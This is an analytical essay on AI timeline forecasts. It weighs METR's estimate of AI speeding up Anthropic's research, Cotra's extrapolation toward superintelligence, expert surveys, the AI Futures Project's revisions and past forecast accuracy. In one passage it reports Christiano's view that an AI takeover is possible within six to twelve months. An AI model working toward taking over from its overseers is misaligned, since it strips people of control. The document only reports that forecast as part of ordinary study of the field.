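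METR was confident that faster growth in training runs was not the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7 for its forecasts. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

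Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times on average. METR's earlier developer trial gave it good reason to treat these estimates as very loose evidence, as it did.

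Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. METR had ruled out the computing used for training, but laboratories also use computing for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more computing. Under Greenblatt's rule, if labor and experimental computing grow by the same factor, computing produces 45% of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half, so AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of less than 1.5. The extra experiments may still be an indirect result of AI, since its usefulness is the reason to pay for them, but a feedback loop that depends on buying chips is slower and more expensive than one that depends on improving software.

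Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR said readers now have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

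The redactions weaken the case for the 80% figure more than the case for the 1.9, because readers can see the main benchmark analysis and how it changes under other assumptions, but much of the reasoning about causes is missing. There is little sign that Anthropic was trying to make its progress look fast. In August it had publicly put the speedup below a factor of two, while METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

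### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google reached a very different conclusion a few weeks earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), published by Decrypt, adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend. Google attributed the higher score to more computing and organizational investment.

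Kavukcuoglu then called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's gains, in an interview published on November 29. The two statements are compatible. Suppose that harder ideas would have slowed Google's progress to 70% of its usual rate, and that AI makes research 1.4 times as fast. The result is 98% of the usual rate, so the index rises steadily even though AI is doing a great deal. (He may also have had newer models in mind, and an executive's remark in an interview is looser than a finding in a safety report.)

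Google and Anthropic both used an internal index to measure progress against their own past, so definitions alone can't explain why Google found a steady rate and Anthropic found nearly a doubling. The results don't contradict each other, since the companies may use AI differently or have different bottlenecks. If some laboratories have sped up and others have not, an average over them would fall between the two results, as METR's 1.4 does. But if AI were a strong and general accelerator, a company with Google's models and computing power should have sped up too. Google's result is therefore evidence against extending Anthropic's figure to the whole field.

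There is much less evidence about OpenAI. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding consistent with what OpenAI has been saying, but that is a broad impression and can't be compared with an index. OpenAI's public models have kept up with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, but this doesn't show how much AI contributed to their progress.

### Cotra's extrapolation

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's assessment, argues that the assessment points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

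Cotra begins by working backward from models to researchers. AI progress comes from bigger training runs and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

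Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. She gives the two equal weight and assumes that computing power for experiments stays on its old trend. Under those assumptions, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in methods, so making methods improve two to three times faster takes a labor speedup of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to grow to keep up the new pace for several months. This brings her estimate of the labor speedup to about ten times, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside.

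Cotra notes that the 12-fold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff matches her estimate surprisingly well, but the agreement is weak support. Kwa's central estimate for the spring was 2.5, so AI would have had to improve a great deal over the summer to explain the difference. Cotra's estimate is also very sensitive to its starting point. If AI makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast, and methods used to contribute half of that progress, then methods improve 1.6 times as fast and labor needs a speedup of only about 2.6 times, which is close to what Kwa inferred from the code.

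In a simplified version of the argument, the pace of progress doubles each time models improve by a fixed amount, measured in years of progress at the original pace. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so the pace becomes infinite in a finite time.

| Progress needed to double the pace | Wait if the pace is now 2 times the old one | Wait if it is now 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year's worth | 9 months | 12 months |
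| 2 years' worth | 17 months | 25 months |
| 4 years' worth | 35 months | 49 months |

Progress over the past year gives a rough idea of which row applies. If AI went from not speeding up research at all to making it 1.7 times as fast while Anthropic's models made 1.9 years' worth of progress, doubling the pace takes about 2.5 years' worth of progress, and the wait is nearly two years. AI was already helping somewhat in October 2025, so both estimates are probably too low. By this reckoning, "within a year" requires considerably stronger feedback than there has been so far.

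The extrapolation needs several things to be true:

1. AI itself, rather than more staff or experimental computing, causes most of the present acceleration.
2. Scores on well-specified tasks reflect the ability to do research, including choosing what to try.
3. Each improvement in the models speeds up researchers by more than the remaining ideas get harder.
4. Experiments, chips and money do not become bottlenecks within the year.
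5. AI that is superhuman at AI research soon becomes superhuman at nearly everything else.
6. No government or company deliberately slows the work down.

Cotra's own reasoning makes compounding less certain. Her argument that a doubled pace of progress implies a tenfold speedup in labor depends on new ideas getting harder to find. But if researchers must keep getting faster to sustain the doubled pace, part of each new gain only offsets that growing difficulty. METR's main result fits that possibility, since it shows a single faster trend since October 2025 and does not show the pace rising month after month.

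Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the result makes an intelligence explosion moderately more likely. He was most impressed that a moderate rise in capability had produced so much research labor. He also argues that if labor doubled the speed of research, computing power can't already be a strict limit, although it could become one later. Tadepalli's point about experiments weakens that argument, because if Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew along with its labor, the past year can't show what labor achieves alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

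The step from automating AI research to automating everything else has the least evidence behind it. Tadepalli writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines usually expect the difficulty to be in this step, for instance in collecting data on work outside AI research. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, so its findings should not change these people's minds about what happens after that.

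### What the next year could show

Cotra's argument leads to predictions that people can check by November 2027, mostly with existing measurements. Another year at the recent rate would raise the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 174 to 188, and a year at twice that rate would raise it to 202. If the doubled rate also doubled again with every two years' worth of progress (28 points), the score would reach about 222.

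| What to watch | Evidence for compounding | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Best public score on Epoch AI's index | Well above 202, with each half-year's gain larger than the last | Near 188, or a steady climb to 202 |
| Other laboratories | Google's internal index also speeds up | Anthropic remains the exception |
| Human part in Google's code changes | Falls far below 88% while quality holds up | Stays near 88% |
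| Experimental computing | Progress speeds up although computing grows no faster | Progress speeds up only where computing does |
| Open-ended work, as in Epoch AI's office trial | Models meet the standard for employees | Scores climb but the work still needs redoing |

Steady progress at twice the old rate would still bring human-level AI much sooner, so it would be evidence against Cotra's date but wouldn't support a long forecast. The row on open-ended work is the most relevant to human-level AI.

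Two things could spoil the test. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on September 12 for the industry to slow down. If laboratories did so, a missed date would be weak evidence about the strength of the feedback. The measurements may also stop working. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A flat score in 2027 might therefore mean only that the measurements could no longer detect improvement.

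## What forecasters predict and how sure they say they are

Aaronson's forecast was less unusual in 2009 than it seems now. In 2006, the organizers of a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research asked the audience how soon machines might be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said it would take more than 50 years, 50 said it would never happen, and 23 expected it within 50 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) published these votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* alongside their own survey, which asked for probabilities as well as dates.

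### Surveys from 2012 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom contacted about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, so the 10% and 90% dates were about half a century apart.

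The 2040 figure depends heavily on people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, who made up 72 of the 170 respondents. 65% of the attendees replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited AI authors and 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. The attendees' median was 2040, while the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050.

Respondents could also answer "never", which 4% did for the 50% date and 16.5% did for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians, so 2075 is somewhat too early as a summary of everyone's view. Oddly, 18% said in reply to another question that no research method would ever contribute to such machines.

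The computer scientist Oren Etzioni found more doubt when he polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence. According to Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 67.5% expected it to take more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni offered only four options, so someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years had to give the same answer as someone who expected it in 3,000.

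AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report the dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of human-level AI from all three rounds. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers and gives the dates for an 80% chance.

| Survey | Milestone | Answers | 10% | 50% | Later date |
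|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 (90%) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2110 (80%) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 97 | 2036 | 2138 | – |
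| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same | 202 | 2050 | 2164 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2843 (80%) |

The median forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 respondents collectively thought the milestone for every occupation would more likely than not come after 2100, but they gave just over a 20% chance that the milestone for every task would come that late.

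The date of 2843 supports Aaronson less than it seems to, because it results mostly from AI Impacts averaging everyone's probability for each year. Adamczewski found that the probabilities people gave for occupations by 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The average can't reach 80% until enough people in the low cluster give higher probabilities, and some of them don't do so for dates less than centuries away. Combining the two questions and using the median respondent instead gives 20%, 50% and 80% dates of 2048, 2073 and 2103.

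Respondents in 2023 also disagreed about feedback. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked 299 of them whether AI that did nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29% thought this likely or quite likely, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would follow within two years of high-level machine intelligence. These questions are about what happens once AI does most research, so the answers don't show how much feedback respondents had assumed in their forecast dates.

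### How wording moves the dates

AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same probability curve, so a consistent person's answers would match. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

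The effect was just as clear for a single job, retail sales. Only about 15% of people asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople said 2043 or later. But when others were asked for the chance by 2043, their median answer was 50%. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gets more accurate answers, so they weight both equally.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. The two answers differed by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and about 70 in 2023. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply in 74 years, but expected the automation of AI research to take 124. These forecasts conflict, because AI research itself consists of tasks.

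Both wording effects are larger than the 13-year shift that followed a year of remarkable progress. Wording alone therefore makes a median date from one of these surveys uncertain by at least a couple of decades, apart from any error in the experts' judgment. Changes between rounds are more trustworthy because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical.

### The experts' current forecasts

In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the LEAP experts gave even odds of AGI by the late 2050s and a 20% chance that it would come "after 2100 or never". The panel's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does come by then, their median year was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

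The panel's opinions had changed only modestly over the previous nine months. The Institute asks panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Experts' stated ranges can be too narrow even when their medians are sensible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, a typical expert's spread is only about 70% as wide as the whole panel's. An expert who considered the others equally well informed should adopt a spread close to the panel's.

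The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. When asked how much their views on timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot". But by Adamczewski's calculation, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that one question asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", which is different from asking how likely rapid progress is. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is then 34% and the most likely share is 10%, neither of which matches the forecaster's 30% probability.

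Forecasters answer the AGI question of 2026 with a probability, which avoids that mistake. But the question is about when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 and then five years of argument about it should answer 2045.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts more often and more publicly than almost anyone else. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median year for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder to achieve than human-level AI.

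In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. That was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single year he thought most likely, though many readers took the title as a firm prediction. His median was already 2028. The median was later because AI might take decades longer than expected but can't arrive in the past. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, compared the scenario to an "80th percentile fast scenario". Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with a new median and so overstated how far the forecast had moved.

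| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected the model and allowed for evidence that AI slowed programmers down; Kokotajlo talked with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
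| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | METR's time horizons were doubling faster, and coding agents had become much more useful |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The last row is approximate because the project published a range for the whole group, a 35–65% chance before 2028.

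A forecaster who is unsure by several years should expect new evidence to move the median by a year or two, in a direction no one could predict beforehand. Kokotajlo's median fits this pattern, since it moved later throughout 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Such revisions aren't a fault unless they are large compared with the uncertainty the forecaster had stated.

That uncertainty varied enormously within the project. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August for the automated coder, AI that can take over a company's programming:

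| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model, but the gap between the 10% and 90% dates is just over three years for Kokotajlo and more than 43 for Lifland. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, because doing so had improved his previous forecast. Halstead thought the model's nearly 90% chance by January 2035 was too confident and lowered it to 80%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he had reached almost the same date by extrapolating from time horizons, programming speed and company revenue.

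Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three of those extrapolations and ran them through the same model, so they are less independent than they seem. The authors acknowledge that they may have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

### A surprise of under 4%

Twelve weeks later, the project inferred from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo, who made the project's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

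The surprise is a reason to trust the model less, although events with a 4% chance do happen and METR's figure may be too high. Suppose that in August someone saw a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and thought that if it was, a speedup of at least 1.7 had a 20% chance instead of 4%. Observing that speedup would raise their estimate of the chance that the model is wrong from 20% to 56%. If a model is wrong about a quantity three months ahead, it is also weak support for a narrow range for events a year or more ahead.

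Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the model's runs that matched the new speedup. In these runs, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The median moved later when they also required the runs to show a speedup of 1.2 in May, because that implied slower growth. This selection is sensible if the model is basically right and only its inputs were off, but if its structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

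Their forecast also draws on several simpler projections, which put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of these assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration, and still predicts its arrival by the end of 2027. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027. This is a large change for Lifland, whose median in August for the easier milestone of automated programming was 2030.

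The probability of AGI before 2028 also rose. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog cites Kokotajlo's earlier figure as 23%, well below the group's new range of 35–65%. The size of the change suggests that the August ranges were too narrow on the early side. It doesn't show that the November dates are right, and the same model error could make them too early.

Since August, the project has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It is now calling for a pause, and if a pause delayed AI past the dates it forecast, those dates would not count as wrong.

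### The range of opinion in late 2026

METR's assessment also led people outside the project to change their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the reactions. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

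Leaders of AI companies generally give some of the earliest forecasts. Brockman and Huang consider AGI already here. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but they also see unreleased models. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that these leaders have recently been only a little too optimistic.

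These people are forecasting very different events, so the table groups their answers by milestone.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Median | Stated range or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | 2027 | July 2027 to mid-2028 from the simpler projections |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz | Not stated | Under 50% in 2027; probably by the end of 2028 |
| AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
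| AGI as LEAP defines it | LEAP experts | Late 2050s | About 20% by 2039, 60% by 2065; 20% after 2100 or never |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | LEAP superforecasters | 2047 if it comes before 2100 | 20% after 2100 or never |
| AGI, undefined | Brockman and Huang | Already here | None |
| Superintelligence | Patel | By 2030 | None |
| AI takeover | Christiano | Not stated | Possible within 6–12 months |
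| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Brooks | Not stated | Not before 2050 |
| Human-level AI in software | Landgrebe and Smith | Never | None |

Most of the disagreement between Christiano and Brooks could disappear if they forecast the same event. The gap between the AI Futures Project and LEAP is harder to explain this way. The project expects AI to match the top experts around the end of 2027, whereas LEAP's experts expect it to beat the 90th percentile in the late 2050s. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale at a limited cost and most of the panel to accept it as AGI, but those conditions should account for only some years of the three-decade gap.

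LEAP's experts also answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment, so the dates they give next will probably be earlier. But their view of AI's impact had changed little in nine months, which suggests that most of the gap will remain.

### Forecasts of centuries

Almost no one publishing forecasts with dates in late 2026 still thinks human-level AI is most likely centuries away. Aaronson has withdrawn his estimate. Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries and Brooks's of "maybe many hundred" years both date from 2017, before large language models. Brooks's newer dates for robots are lower limits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, among the best-known skeptics of rapid change, give no date for human-level AI.

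Some forecasts still include long waits. In the 2023 survey, at least 15% of the respondents who named years said it would take 200 years or more to reach even odds of automating every occupation, but those occupations include physical work. When AI Impacts asked about every task, the typical even-odds answer was 20 years, and most of the longest answers were still in decades. LEAP's 20% for "after 2100 or never" is probably the best current measure of experts' doubt, but nobody knows how much of that 20% falls before 3000.

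This is a large change from the views of the Dartmouth audience in 2006, but it may not mean that thousands of experts independently concluded that Aaronson was wrong.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement is strong evidence only if the people who agree could have made different mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging

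*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,714 researchers who answered the question about every task in 2023 are worth about ten independent forecasters. At 0.5, they are worth two.

Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of human-level AI, but there are reasons to think it is high. Forecasters openly learn from each other. Lifland attributes one of his moves toward an earlier date partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo set one of his inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. Learning from well-informed colleagues improves each forecast, but it also gives the forecasts more errors in common. In April the AI Futures Project counted company researchers' predictions as some evidence that automated AI research is near, though it noted that many other researchers disagree.

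Forecasters also share assumptions that have little to do with computer science. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the main disagreements concern how technology develops over long periods, and that technical expertise can't settle them. Someone who sees history as a long acceleration will read a rising curve differently from someone who expects every such curve to flatten. The belief in acceleration is older than computers. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

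The 2016 survey offers some support for Fisher and Severini. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. The respondents all worked in the same field and published at the same conferences, so differences in technical knowledge probably don't explain the gap. By 2023, respondents from Asia expected the milestone only 11 years earlier than everyone else. The gap may have narrowed because better evidence brought the forecasts closer together, or because respondents had all begun listening to the same people.

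Agreement among skeptics should be discounted in the same way. The Dartmouth audience had lived through the same decades of disappointing AI, so 100 similar votes that human-level AI would take a long time or never arrive were not 100 independent pieces of evidence.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years, though none seems especially reliable. They had all watched the same models improve, and that improvement is evidence that should count only once, however many people respond to it. Someone who has already taken METR's assessment into account should therefore change their own estimate very little on learning that a dozen other people moved their dates after reading it.

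## How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasters' past record is a better guide to whether they are right than how many of them agree. However, most of that record concerns questions other than the arrival of human-level AI.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they give. Checking this takes forecasts of many events, but human-level AI can first arrive only once. Calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall rate at which such events happen, could be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones.

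The logarithmic score takes account of both. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what actually happened, the penalty is

−log₂ *p* bits,

and a lower total is better. On average, forecasters keep their penalty lowest by stating the probabilities they really believe.

If one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, the first loses 4.3 bits and the second loses 10. If it doesn't happen, they lose 0.074 and 0.001 bits. The second forecaster therefore needs about 78 other such events not to happen to catch up with the first. Anyone who gave the event no chance loses infinitely many bits and can never catch up.

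### Too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still can't, more than forty years after his 1985 deadline. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

In a talk on such predictions, the researcher Stuart Armstrong said the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting more or less predicted AGI after a few months' work. Their written proposal was more careful, and promised a significant advance on at least one problem over a summer. Armstrong added that in 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed AI had nearly reached its limits. Simon and Dreyfus thus made opposite mistakes in the same year. Armstrong concluded that forecasters should widen their error bars.

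Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They concluded that expert predictions contradicted one another and looked just like non-expert predictions and earlier predictions that had failed.

The clustering is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that forecasters ignore the evidence. If human-level AI had the same chance of arriving every year, a sensible forecaster would predict the same wait every year. A median wait of 20 years corresponds to a yearly chance of 3.4%. The long wait so far is evidence against that figure, because a 3.4% yearly chance starting in 1956 would leave only a 9% chance that human-level AI still hadn't arrived by 2026.

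The comparison between experts and non-experts had a worse problem, which Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public dataset didn't record which people were experts. The correction doesn't settle whether experts do better. A reader who reanalyzed the data by group, in a comment on AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, found that most of the clustering remained, at 10 to 25 years ahead. Cleaning the data for AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut it from 95 predictions to 65 but moved the average date only from 2040 to 2046.

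The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed by then, so a collection of failures leaves out nearly everyone who expected a long wait. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old ones with new ones. It also describes Donald Michie's survey of 63 researchers in the early 1970s, who were more pessimistic than the six people whose early public statements are in the dataset. Most of those surveyed didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Much of early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism comes from the few who made public predictions.

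At least one forecast, made in 2012, put the arrival of AI a thousand years away, in 3012. A chart that Coefficient Giving reproduces leaves out this forecast.

People still predict AI advances too early. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 such forecasts by 30 named people, and 21 of the forecasts date from 2016 or later. But the list can't be used to measure anyone's calibration, because it leaves out forecasts that came true and those that predicted too late a date.

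### Too late

In 2016, 352 researchers answered AI Impacts' first survey, which included questions about when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with what had happened and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace "just right". By then, AI had started writing high school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or win at Angry Birds.

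Later forecasts more often predicted slower progress than occurred, at least on tests of ability. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of the research literature.

The best-known miss comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, deliberated in four stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score.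 Under logarithmic scoring, which penalizes forecasters more the less likely they thought the actual outcome was, the superforecasters' penalty was 5.4 bits and the AI experts' was 3.5.

Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated its progress most, while AI experts did better. He thought that a person would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

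| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, higher than most | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
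| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, which earned him a penalty of 3.8 bits. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

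Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can climb. On the usual curve of progress, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score near zero may be only a few steps from 50%.

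Todd reports that AI could do three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by April 2026. This conflicts with the figure of only 70 minutes that Huxiu reports for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is used to project when AI will automate programming. If Todd is right, projections that start from 70 minutes put that date roughly a year too late.

Todd's ranking of the groups deserves some caution, because people who always predict fast progress will look best when progress speeds up, whether or not they have any skill. Company leaders would probably rank lower if he had scored 2016 to 2020. The misses also aren't independent, because one surprise, the faster trend since 2024, could explain most of them. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

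Other forecasts for the same period did well. Epoch AI checked the 2025 forecasting survey and found that the median respondent had expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of that year, close to the actual 40.7%. The median forecast was too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%), and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill. It was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88% against 81%).

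### Grading *AI 2027*

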